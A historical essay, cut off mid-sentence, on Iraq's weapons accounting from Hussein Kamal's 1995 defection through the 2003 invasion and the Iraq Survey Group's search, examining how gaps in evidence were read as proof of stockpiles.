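In the summer of 1995 Iraq seemed close to a favourable verdict on everything except its biological programme. UNSCOM reported on 20 June that Iraq had lost the essential parts of its missile and chemical programmes. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of that report, UNSCOM did not think the remaining uncertainties in those two areas reflected an attempt to hide a programme. Iraq wanted the oil embargo lifted and threatened to end all cooperation on 31 August if it saw no progress.

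On 8 August Hussein Kamal, who had directed the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq began to change its position before inspectors had questioned him. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported that the government withdrew the deadline and invited Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, to Baghdad. On 17 August Iraq said its two-week-old biological declaration was void and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agent. It then led inspectors to the Haidar chicken farm, where they collected about 150 crates of documents on the banned programmes. Iraq said Kamal had hidden them without the government's knowledge.

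The crates held more than a million pages, but UNSCOM doubted that the collection was complete. Aerial photographs showed that somebody had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the inspectors arrived. The crates contained no papers from the defence ministry and only about 200 documents on biological weapons. One report from al-Atheer, a nuclear weapons site, described how staff there had carried out the concealment orders of April 1991 by moving papers, altering buildings and holding mock inspections. This cast doubt on the claim that Kamal had acted alone.

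Ekeus met Kamal in Amman on the evening of 22 August. Iraq had already handed over the farm documents by then, although people often describe them as a result of what Kamal told the UN. In UNSCOM's record of the meeting, the *Note for the File*, Ekeus speaks of studying them. The note covers about three hours of conversation. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM also attended, and an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court translated Kamal's Arabic.

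When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, Kamal answered that "nothing remained". On missiles, he said there was "not a single missile left". Later he said he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, and added, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

Kamal told the inspectors that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and nuclear designs on microfiche. He said the Special Republican Guard was hiding two Russian-made launchers in the same place as computer disks with nuclear information. Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles. Kamal replied that keeping them was the first step towards resuming production.

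The record has weaknesses. It consists of Smidovich's notes of an interpreter's translation, not a verbatim transcript. Kamal said several times that he could not remember names or details. Some questions were leading. For example, Ekeus suggested the figure of 25 biological warheads, and Kamal agreed. Kamal also gave conflicting answers about when the destruction happened, saying first that it was after inspections began, then before the inspectors came, then in the month they came. These answers may refer to different inspections, since Iraq blew up most of the weapons after the first nuclear inspections and before the first biological one, but nobody asked him to explain.

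Some of what Kamal said was probably wrong. He denied that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to build a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq had just admitted it to the IAEA. He also said that two Russian launchers were hidden, but told the inspectors that he had no precise information about the launchers. His claim is unlikely to be true, because in August 1997 UNSCOM identified the wreckage of all ten combat launchers that Iraq had imported, a number that the supplier confirmed.

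He was more credible on the destruction of the weapons because he said he had ordered part of it himself. He had little reason to help Saddam. He told the inspectors he would work against the regime, and a defector who wanted foreign support would have done better to say that Iraq still had the weapons. But he did have a reputation to protect, and he mocked the Iraqi claim that he was to blame for the concealment. His statement was strong evidence, but the inspectors would still have needed to check it against the wreckage.

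Ekeus discussed the meeting with journalists the next day, as footage in Reuters' *Jordan* (1995) shows, but UNSCOM did not publish what Kamal had said about the destruction. The Asia Times (2003) recounted that Kamal returned to Iraq early in 1996 after pleas from his family and assurances from Baghdad. He died there, so inspectors could not question him further.

Kamal's defection then became a standard example of Iraqi deceit. The Iraq Inquiry records that in 1998 Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, said that after Kamal left, UNSCOM had to face the fact that Iraq had "successfully implemented concealment on a large scale". That was true, and Kamal had exposed hidden documents and a history of lying. But he had also said that the arsenal was gone, and anyone who knew only about the concealment would have concluded that he had exposed hidden weapons.

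The full statement became public early in 2003, shortly before the invasion, when *Newsweek* and the BBC obtained the UN note. According to the American news programme Democracy Now!, *Newsweek* reported that the inspectors had kept Kamal's statement quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. A CIA spokesman called the magazine's report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". The note confirms *Newsweek*'s main point, that Kamal said Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Secrecy may have made sense as a tactic in 1995, when UNSCOM could not yet verify the statement, but because of it the public did not learn for more than seven years that the most important Iraqi witness had supported Iraq's central claim.

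Iraq's disclosures in 1995 made inspectors and Western governments more suspicious, according to a 2006 CIA review described in *Iraq's Rejection Of UN Inspectors Led To Mistrust Over WMD* (2019), on the blog Musings on Iraq. Iraq had been hiding more than a million pages of documents while assuring UNSCOM that it had nothing left to declare, and the inspectors could not know whether more were hidden elsewhere. In June 1996 UNSCOM set up a section to investigate how Iraq's security organisations, including the Special Republican Guard, hid weapons and documents. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, written for the Security Council's June 1998 briefing, Amir al-Sa'adi called it ironic that UNSCOM had responded to Iraq's disclosure in this way.

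### What was still unresolved

When UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in January 1999, it had high confidence in its figures for the chemical weapons Iraq had handed over, some confidence in those for weapons lost to bombing in the Gulf War, and less in those for weapons Iraq had destroyed on its own. Most of the priority issues it had listed in June 1998 were still open. UNSCOM warned that even complete answers to them would not provide a full accounting, though they would make it easier to treat the smaller gaps as unimportant.

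| Area | What UNSCOM still wanted Iraq to explain or prove |
|---|---|
| Missiles | The contents, hiding places and destruction dates of the special warheads |
| | About 50 conventional warheads |
| | More than 500 tonnes of missile propellant |
| | Seven Iraqi-made missiles |
| | Major parts for Iraqi-made missiles |
| Chemical weapons | A difference of about 6,000 bombs between two Iraqi figures for use in the 1980s |
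| | 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent |
| | About 500 R-400 bombs |
| | How much VX Iraq made, and whether it put any into weapons |
| | Production equipment moved out of al-Muthanna |
| Biological weapons | The entire programme |

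## 1999 to March 2003: how missing proof became a case for war

In its last report to the Security Council, which Türk and van Walsum circulated in January 1999, UNSCOM described Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons as "not able to be verified". It did not claim that Iraq still had such weapons. By early 2003 the American and British governments were saying publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although nobody had found a stockpile since UNSCOM's report.

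### How an open question became a stockpile

UNSCOM had encouraged readers to treat the gaps as a sign of guilt. If Iraq could not settle the priority issues, it wrote, this "would point to more ominous explanations" for other things it had not verified. It also held the "strong view" that the documents it wanted still existed in Iraq. Iraq had deceived UNSCOM often enough to make both inferences reasonable, but they largely excluded the possibility that Iraq could not settle the issues because it had destroyed the evidence.

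The Council sought a second opinion from a panel of 20 experts, including Charles Duelfer, who later led the ISG. The panel's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999) that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". The panel thought that further investigation might be reaching an impasse. It accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, and said that how much to tolerate was "a policy judgement". It also considered making the remaining questions part of a stronger long-term monitoring system, in which inspectors would watch for new production while still investigating the old weapons.

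The resolution that created UNMOVIC in December 1999 combined stronger monitoring with a list of "key remaining disarmament tasks". The Council wanted each task to be clear and precise, which UNMOVIC understood as protecting Iraq from inspectors who kept raising their demands. Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, and so gave up its best chance to supplement an argument about old records with evidence about what it was doing at the time.

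American intelligence agencies had relied heavily on the inspectors and had little new information of comparable quality after 1998, but their language was firm. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a July 2002 paper from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, stated that "Iraq has stockpiles" of chemical and biological agents and munitions. In August, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

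In October the agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. The US Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and the agencies had high confidence in this judgment. They also admitted lacking specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. They had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, but estimated it at between 100 and 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year.

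On missiles, the agencies stated their inference openly: "Gaps in Iraqi accounting to UNSCOM suggest" that Saddam had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. Yet UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the imported missiles, and most of the other gaps concerned warheads, parts and propellant. UNSCOM had argued that keeping the propellant would be a sign of keeping missiles, since Iraq had no other use for it. That argument was sound, but it depended on Iraq having kept propellant, and UNSCOM knew only that Iraq could not document the destruction of more than 500 tonnes. An analyst who overlooked the difference could treat missing records as evidence that Iraq had kept propellant, and therefore missiles.

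The public version of the estimate expressed more certainty than the classified one. The classified text opened with a sentence about Iraq's weapons programmes that began "We judge that Iraq has continued". The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), cut the words "We judge that". It also left out the admission that the agencies had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. The public could not see these changes until the White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003. An appendix published by the Australian Parliament marks the words missing from the public version.

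Political leaders combined the gaps inspectors had found in Iraq's accounts with the intelligence agencies' judgments. In the House of Commons on 24 September 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair listed the materials that UNSCOM had found unaccounted for, then said British intelligence had concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was still producing them (Hansard, 2002). In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October, President George W. Bush said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq had probably made two to four times as much biological agent as it admitted. He called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". The inspectors had estimated what Iraq could have produced with its equipment and supplies, but had not established that it had produced this amount or that any of it still existed. Congress authorised the use of force later that week.

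### The December 2002 declaration

On 8 November 2002, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and required a new declaration within 30 days. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would put Iraq in further "material breach" of its obligations. The United States intended the declaration as an early test of Iraq's honesty.

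On 7 December Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages. It described the old weapons programmes again, along with Iraq's civilian chemical and biological work and its missile projects, and stated that Iraq had done nothing forbidden since the inspectors left in 1998. Blix told the Council in February that the declaration had "missed the opportunity" to provide new evidence on the questions left open in 1999, such as those about anthrax, VX and long-range missiles. He thought this was perhaps the most important problem the inspectors faced.

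Some of Iraq's failures had nothing to do with lost records. It listed fewer than 132 experts, specialists and technicians for its entire chemical weapons programme, but UNMOVIC had the names of more than 325 people who had done research or held responsible production jobs at al-Muthanna alone. In Iraq's regular monitoring declarations, UNMOVIC found almost 500 missile-related imports for which Iraq had not properly identified the supplier. Iraq often wrote that foreign goods came from the "local market". It could presumably have named more of its own scientists and suppliers if it had wanted to.

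Iraq had also tested a new missile, the al-Samoud 2, to 183 kilometres, 33 more than Resolution 687 allowed, and had illegally imported about 380 engines for it. But it declared both the missile and the engines, and in March 2003 it began destroying the missiles under supervision.

Iraq had no good way to prove that its weapons were gone. On 12 March 2003, Blair described to Parliament a proposed test that gave Iraq only two ways to comply. It could produce either "the thousands of litres of anthrax unaccounted for" or documents showing what had happened to it (Hansard, 2003). Iraq could hand over anthrax only if it still had some. If it had poured the anthrax away and destroyed the paperwork, it might have been unable to do either.

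Blix said he could understand that it might not always be easy for Iraq to provide the evidence, but that finding it was Iraq's job, not the inspectors'. In February Iraq proposed using chemical and other technical tests to measure the anthrax and VX ingredients it had destroyed in 1991. UNMOVIC's experts were not hopeful that anyone could measure what Iraq had poured into the ground so long ago. They still wanted documents and testimony from the people who had done the work.

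Disclosure could also make Iraq's position worse. In late 2002 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the air force document that it had taken back from UNSCOM's chief inspector in 1998, and that inspectors had demanded for four years. UNMOVIC calculated from the document's figures that about 6,500 chemical bombs, holding some 1,000 tonnes of agent, were unaccounted for, and that number became part of the public argument against Iraq.

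The declaration was therefore poor evidence of whether Iraq had weapons. Iraq would have denied having them and offered little or no new proof whether it was hiding them or had destroyed them along with most of the proof. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, considered only the possibility that Iraq was hiding them. He told the Council that Iraq had meant to "overwhelm" the inspectors with useless information about permitted weapons.

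### Powell and Blix before the Security Council

Powell presented the American case on 5 February 2003. The White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), shows that he went from missing evidence to a claim that Iraq had weapons within a few minutes. He began with chemical weapons, saying that Saddam had "never accounted for" 550 mustard shells, 30,000 empty munitions and enough ingredients to raise his stockpile to as much as 500 tons of agent. He added the 1,000 tons of agent in the 6,500 bombs. He said that the United States had evidence that these weapons had existed, but that Iraq had not shown what became of them.

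Up to this point Powell had largely repeated what the inspectors reported. Later he gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq "today has a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons" of agent. Soon afterwards he said, "Saddam Hussein has chemical weapons." Powell used the figure of 500 tons twice in the speech, first as a total that Iraq might reach with the missing ingredients and then as the upper end of an existing stockpile.

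Powell argued similarly about biological weapons. Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, and UNSCOM estimated that it could have made 25,000. Powell said Saddam had not "verifiably accounted for" even a teaspoonful, which was a statement about what Iraq had proved. But he ended the biological section by saying, "There can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons".

| Subject | What the inspectors had reported | What American officials inferred |
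|---|---|---|
| Scud-type missiles | Two of 819 imported missiles and seven Iraqi-made missiles unaccounted for | A hidden force of up to a few dozen |
| Chemical agent | Missing ingredients and munitions, and a conflict between two Iraqi figures for bombs used in the 1980s | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons |
| Anthrax | 8,500 litres declared, and capacity to have made up to 25,000 | "No doubt" that Iraq had biological weapons |

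Besides citing the gaps, Powell played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described defectors' reports. Some of this would have been strong evidence if true. The rest could have had an innocent explanation, but that was hard to take seriously for anyone who already assumed that the missing weapons existed.

In one intercept, an officer told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up in wireless instructions. Powell said this confirmed that Iraq had them. A commander with nerve agents might well give that order, but so might one who had none and feared that inspectors would find an old reference. In another intercept, from 30 January, headquarters told an officer that inspectors were looking at his ammunition for anything forbidden, and reminded him of an earlier order to clear out scrap and abandoned areas. Ten days before, after inspectors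 found 12 empty chemical warheads, Iraq had promised to search for more, so the officers may have been carrying out that search. But headquarters also told the officer to destroy the message, which gave Powell some reason for suspicion.

Powell's photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji showed bunkers with what he said was a decontamination truck nearby, and then the same site without the truck as inspectors arrived. He told the Council that the inspectors "found nothing" and suggested that somebody had warned Iraq. Blix replied on 14 February that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected a visit. He said the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". UNMOVIC had by then carried out more than 400 inspections without notice, at more than 300 sites, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq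 knew in advance where the inspectors were going. Intelligence from governments had led inspectors to nuclear-related documents in one private home, but in other cases to sites with no banned items.

In this briefing, Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent existed. He agreed with Powell that Iraq had to explain the gap, but he considered the agent's existence an open question until it did, while Powell treated the gap as support for a conclusion he had already reached.

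Iraq's reply had little effect. Its ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri (2003), complained in a letter to the UN that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes while Iraq's representative had been given seven to respond. It also helped Powell that many of his critics shared his basic assumption. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research organisation, noted that he had offered no hard evidence for the 100 to 500 tons, but wrote that most experts assumed Iraq still had some chemical weapons and were unsure only whether it had a few or many.

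UNMOVIC's language was sometimes less careful than Blix's. Its working document of 6 March 2003 described a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which "may still exist". The figure came from estimates of how much anthrax Iraq could have grown with nutrient it had not accounted for. "Presumption" suggests much more than an unanswered question, and Blair quoted the sentence accurately when he made the case for war. The same document reported that inspectors had detected no banned chemical or biological activity from 1998 to 2002.

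### The dig at al-Aziziyah

While the Council argued about missing proof, Iraq was digging up physical evidence. It had declared that it destroyed 157 biological R-400 bombs at the al-Aziziyah range in 1991, but UNSCOM had found the remains of 24. On 19 February 2003, Iraq began to excavate the site again and invited UNMOVIC to watch and verify the results, according to a joint press statement by UNMOVIC and the IAEA. The inspectors' statement of 13 March shows that the work was still going on three weeks later (IAEA 2003).

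The diggers recovered eight intact bombs and parts of 96 others, according to UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004). Inspectors took liquid from two of the intact bombs, and laboratory tests found fragments of anthrax DNA and the chemicals that Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. This was better evidence than a casing alone, and it supported Iraq's account of where the bombs were, what some had contained and what the crews had done to the contents. UNMOVIC (2003) later had a reference laboratory examine the DNA to identify the strain.

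The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* puts the total at 128 of the declared 157 bombs, or 82 per cent, including the 24 that UNSCOM had found. Amir al-Sa'adi, who had set out the options for concealment in April 1991 and was now Saddam's senior adviser on weapons, told reporters that Iraq had found fragments of nearly all 157. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying, "My task, my only task (is) to remove all excuses for waging war." The inspectors' count was lower, but some of the 29 missing bombs may never have been there. If Mahmud Bilal's later figure of 133 or 134 was right, the excavations had accounted for all but five or six.

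The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* reports that Blix told the Council in March that Iraq should follow the dig with "a serious and credible effort" to establish how many R-400 bombs it had made. According to UNMOVIC's final quarterly report under Blix, summarised in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), the dig supported some of Iraq's earlier statements but could not verify how much biological agent Iraq had destroyed, let alone how much it had produced.

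On 12 February Iraq also sent UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemical weapons materials in 1991, and it later named people who had helped destroy anthrax. Inspectors conducted only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested, partly because many scientists refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder. The inspectors left on 18 March without interviewing the people who had destroyed the anthrax. Blix thought such interviews might have helped, although fear of the government would have made any testimony less reliable.

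On the day the inspectors left in March 2003, Blair asked the House of Commons to approve the use of force. His *2003 Statement on Iraq* listed 10,000 litres of anthrax, up to 6,500 chemical munitions, at least 80 tonnes of mustard gas and "an entire Scud missile programme" among the things unaccounted for when inspectors left in 1998. He said Parliament was being asked to accept that "in the last few years" Saddam had decided to destroy those weapons on his own, and called the claim "palpably absurd".

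Iraq actually said that it had destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991, as Blair had acknowledged earlier in the speech when describing its admission of March 1992. By moving the destruction to the years after 1998, he made it seem that Saddam had disarmed only once nobody was forcing him to. The true chronology was easier to believe, because in 1991 Iraq had feared an attack if inspectors found its hidden weapons. Blair also described Hussein Kamal's defection without mentioning that Kamal had said the weapons were gone. A few months later the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, conceded that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons before the war, and The Independent asked whether Rumsfeld too was being "palpably absurd".

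### How much the gap should have counted

A gap in the accounts is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that a cheating state is more likely to have one than an honest state. Analysts therefore have to ask how often an honest state in Iraq's position would have a gap, as well as how often a cheating state would.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and assumes that a cheating Iraq would have incomplete proof 95 per cent of the time. Imagine 100 versions of Iraq. Twenty have hidden weapons, and 19 of those have gaps in their accounts. The other 80 have none. If an honest Iraq would lack complete proof 90 per cent of the time, because it destroyed its weapons in secret and kept few records, then 72 of the 80 also have gaps. An analyst who sees a gap could be looking at any of these 91 countries, of which 19 have weapons:

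(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 21%

The gap has raised the estimate by only about one percentage point. Now suppose the analyst assumes that an honest Iraq would lack proof only 10 per cent of the time. Then only eight of the 80 honest versions have gaps:

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.19 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 70%

Both calculations use the same gap and the same assumption about cheating states. Their results differ only because the analyst expects something different of an honest state in each.

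These numbers are illustrative. Many analysts in 2002 would have started well above 20 per cent, with good reason, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied about its programmes for years. The table shows the results for two starting points.

| How often an honest Iraq would lack proof | Estimate after seeing the gap, starting from 20% | Estimate after seeing the gap, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
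| 90% | 21% | 61% |
| 50% | 32% | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | 93% |

An analyst who put the chance that Iraq had weapons at 60 per cent before considering the gap could reasonably have believed that it probably did. But that belief would have rested on Iraq's history. The gap should have added very little to it if honest states in Iraq's position usually have gaps too.

The probability that an honest Iraq would have had such gaps in its records is debatable. Iraq had often said that a document no longer existed and then produced it, so it was reasonable to think that more records survived. But inspectors had spent years examining wreckage from the 1991 destruction and knew that Iraq had carried it out hastily and documented it poorly. Ten per cent was therefore much too low, and even at 50 per cent the gaps would not have justified the certainty that governments expressed.

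Long lists of missing items could also make the evidence seem stronger than it was. The 1991 destruction and the loss of records could explain much of the missing anthrax, VX, mustard shells and missile propellant, so these gaps were not necessarily separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each of three gaps would, on its own, double the odds that Iraq had weapons. An analyst who started at 20 per cent and treated the gaps as independent would reach 67 per cent. If all three had the same cause and always appeared together, they should count only once, and the estimate would be 33 per cent.

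Finding weapons would have made it more likely that Iraq was hiding others, so hundreds of inspections that found none should have made it somewhat less likely. How much less depends on how well Iraq could have hidden them. If inspectors would miss a hidden arsenal 60 per cent of the time, for example, a 21 per cent estimate of the probability that one existed should fall to about 14 per cent. Powell instead treated the clean bunkers at Taji as a sign of successful concealment. If finding no weapons also proved Iraq's guilt, no inspection could have counted in its favour.

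### What the official inquiries found

The US Senate's intelligence committee published its inquiry in July 2004. Members of the committee had requested the October 2002 estimate only a few weeks before it appeared. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's report, the agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof. It also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on older ones without carrying over the uncertainty in the older ones.

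President Bush appointed a second inquiry, the WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war ..." about Iraq's weapons. It found that the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and did not make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. The president's daily intelligence briefings had made things worse by using attention-grabbing headlines and repeating questionable data.

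Some of the information was invented. Powell's most striking evidence concerned mobile factories for biological agents, which he said an Iraqi chemical engineer had seen in operation. The engineer, codenamed Curveball, was an asylum seeker in Germany, and American intelligence officers did not question him before the war. The WMD Commission concluded that he was a fabricator and that the agencies had relied on him for virtually all their information about the mobile factories. Powell also cited an Iraqi major who had defected. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator, but the October estimate and Powell's speech still used his claims.

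The agencies did not reason from accounting gaps alone. They also had reports of mobile factories, which were fabricated but, if true, would have been direct evidence of a current programme, whatever had happened to the old weapons. The gaps made these reports easier to believe, and believing them made it easier to think that the gaps concealed real weapons. UNMOVIC, which had no direct access to the original sources, looked for mobile factories and found none.

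Both American inquiries concluded that analysts had believed what they wrote and that officials had not pressured them to change it. The Silberman-Robb commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, but a 2008 Senate report compared leaders' public statements with the intelligence behind them. It found that the intelligence generally supported their statements about chemical and biological weapons, but that the statements often left out the agencies' uncertainty.

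In Britain, the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". It also found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons or programmes. The probability example illustrates this omission, since nobody can estimate how an honest Iraq would behave without first considering that Iraq might be honest. British intelligence also withdrew, after the invasion, reports from its own unreliable source, who had said in September 2002 that Iraq had stepped up chemical and biological production.

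According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, Blix told Blair in February 2003 that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 men to invade Iraq and find very little. Blair answered that British intelligence was clear that Saddam had rebuilt his weapons programme.

### How far the misreading caused the war

The inquiries explained why governments believed Iraq had weapons, but that does not settle why the United States invaded. That depends partly on how much risk American leaders would accept. If a 10 per cent chance that Iraq had hidden weapons was enough for them to go to war, they would have invaded whether analysts put the chance at 21 per cent or 70. If they needed better than even odds, the mistaken reading of the evidence could have made the difference.

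The timing suggests that the gap alone was not enough to cause a war. Inspectors had listed most of the same missing items in January 1999, and no invasion followed. In September 2001, al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. American leaders then became much less willing to tolerate a small chance that a hostile state would use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists. The gap could now seem intolerable to them even if it was no more likely than before to mean that Iraq was hiding weapons.

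Many American officials also wanted to remove Saddam for reasons that even a full accounting of Iraq's weapons would not have addressed. A 1998 law had already made it US policy to support efforts to replace his government. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because everyone could agree on it. His remark suggests that some officials would have favoured invasion on other grounds, though it does not mean they doubted that the weapons existed.

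The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the war as an attempt to prevent a future shift in power. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), they model a strong state that cannot be sure whether a weaker rival is secretly arming. If the strong state never attacked without proof, the rival could expect to arm in secret without being attacked. The strong state may therefore attack on incomplete evidence when the weapons would greatly strengthen its rival and it expects to lose little in a war by comparison. Sometimes it will attack a rival that was not arming. In this account, uncertainty is central to the war, but the decision to attack need not involve an error in reasoning.

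Debs and Monteiro's argument works best for nuclear weapons, which would have changed Iraq's power far more than old mustard shells. But Iraq's case was also strongest on nuclear weapons. In early 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities, and expected to be able to give the Council an assessment of its nuclear capabilities soon. The argument therefore depends on American fears about what inspectors had missed, or about what Iraq might do once inspections and sanctions ended. Those fears had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, but leaders motivated mainly by them had a reason to let the inspections continue.

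Ahsan Butt gives the weapons a much smaller part. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019) he argues that leaders in Washington wanted to demonstrate American power after the September 2001 attacks and restore the country's reputation for strength. Defeating the Taliban government in Afghanistan was not enough, while Iraq was a defiant, well-known opponent that the United States expected to beat quickly. His account helps explain why officials began discussing Iraq within days of the attacks, although Iraq had not carried them out. It also fits Washington's more cautious treatment of North Korea, whose nuclear programme was further advanced. But a wish to show strength is hard to separate from a wish to remove a perceived threat, because the same officials could hold both and describe them in similar words.

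The diplomatic record supports the view that the decision to go to war did not depend on whether Iraq could account for its weapons. After the December 2002 declaration, the British government believed that Bush had decided on military action in early 2003 if Saddam was still in power and had not been disarmed. The Iraq Inquiry found that the American administration "entirely" drove the timing, and that at the end of January Blair accepted its timetable for action in mid-March. Iraq began to dig at al-Aziziyah almost three weeks later, when recovering a few more bombs was unlikely to change the agreed schedule.

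The missing proof mattered more to the governments and legislators whose support Washington wanted. Britain could not legally justify an invasion by a wish to change Iraq's government or demonstrate American strength. In his motion to Parliament, Blair argued that the Council's 1990 authorisation of force had revived because Iraq was still breaching its disarmament obligations. Congress had voted days after receiving an estimate that stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed banned weapons. Without the misreading, the United States might still have invaded, but Bush would have found it harder to win over Congress, and Blair would have had a much weaker case for joining him.

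## 2003 to 2005: what the Iraq Survey Group found

American planners expected the invading troops to find chemical weapons in Iraq, and perhaps to be attacked with them. During the war, Expeditionary Task Force-75 searched suspected sites to remove this danger to the troops, so it looked for weapons and did little to establish what had happened to missing ones. The coalition had too few soldiers to guard the sites after checking them, and looters stripped many. Troops ignored some documents and collected others haphazardly, and both sides burned papers. By the time the ISG took over the search, much of the evidence that might have explained the missing weapons was gone.

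### How the ISG worked

The ISG's first commander was Major General Keith Dayton, whose other duties included counterterrorism and the search for an American pilot missing since 1991. The director of central intelligence appointed Kay, and later Duelfer, as special adviser to direct the weapons investigation. By October 2004 the group had some 1,750 people and had visited 1,200 suspect sites, according to the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that month, *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005).

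Kay thought that Iraqis would probably have to lead the ISG to any weapons that existed, so he concentrated on Iraqi sources, captured documents and physical evidence. Duelfer asked the broader question of how Saddam's decisions about weapons had changed over three decades, and he had analysts plot events on a timeline to see what Saddam was reacting to. The *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* describes its conclusions as Duelfer's own independent judgment, not a product of the intelligence agencies. Many of his staff came from those agencies, however, and the governments that had gone to war supported the search. The ISG's failure to find a stockpile is more credible because those governments would have welcomed one.

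More than 900 people in Qatar recorded, summarised and translated captured documents. By September 2004 they had scanned about 36 million pages, and linguists had examined roughly a third, including everything that seemed directly relevant. The ISG had just obtained another 20,000 boxes, roughly doubling the material. It expected the first sorting to take months, so it published its conclusions before linguists had examined most of the documents.

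Analysts questioned the most important detainees repeatedly and set some of them written "homework" on how the government had worked. One debriefer talked with Saddam over several months without offering him anything in return. The detainees mixed freely and could compare the questions they had been asked. They had reason to fear both prosecution and revenge by Saddam's supporters. Most debriefers had no special knowledge of Iraq or its weapons, although the ISG had an expert sit in when it could.

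The ISG considered about 60 of the roughly 200 scientists from the old chemical weapons programme to be key, and it spoke to nearly 30 of them. None admitted to working on chemical weapons after 1991 or knew of anyone suspected of it. They all had the same reason to deny such work. But Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who had directed the 1991 destruction of the munitions, estimated that 400 to 500 people would have had to know about a secret programme. A secret shared that widely would have been hard to keep after the government fell.

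Duelfer wrote that in most ways the ISG could gather less information than the UN inspectors had. Often only a concrete slab remained where a laboratory or factory had stood. From about November 2003 the insurgency made travel so dangerous that investigators needed armoured cars and military escorts. In April 2004 an explosion at a site killed two soldiers protecting an inspection. Analysts typically stayed for only a couple of months, so newcomers kept asking detainees the same questions. Only the chaplain served from the ISG's beginning until the drafting of the report. At any one time the group had about 15 to 20 experts on Iraq's weapons. Several were former UN inspectors who had known the Iraqi scientists for a decade and were harder to deceive.

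### What the search could rule out

Iraq had so many conventional munitions that nobody could check them all for chemical ones. By mid-September 2004 coalition forces had identified 10,049 caches. As the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* acknowledges in its chemical chapter, ISG specialists had fully evaluated less than a quarter of one per cent of them, which means about 25 at most. They also visited the depots where the coalition gathered captured munitions. There they read inventories, picked out types that could carry chemical agent and X-rayed suspicious rounds. In this way they reviewed between 50,000 and 75,000 tons, out of a national total that the ISG put at 600,000 tons or more:

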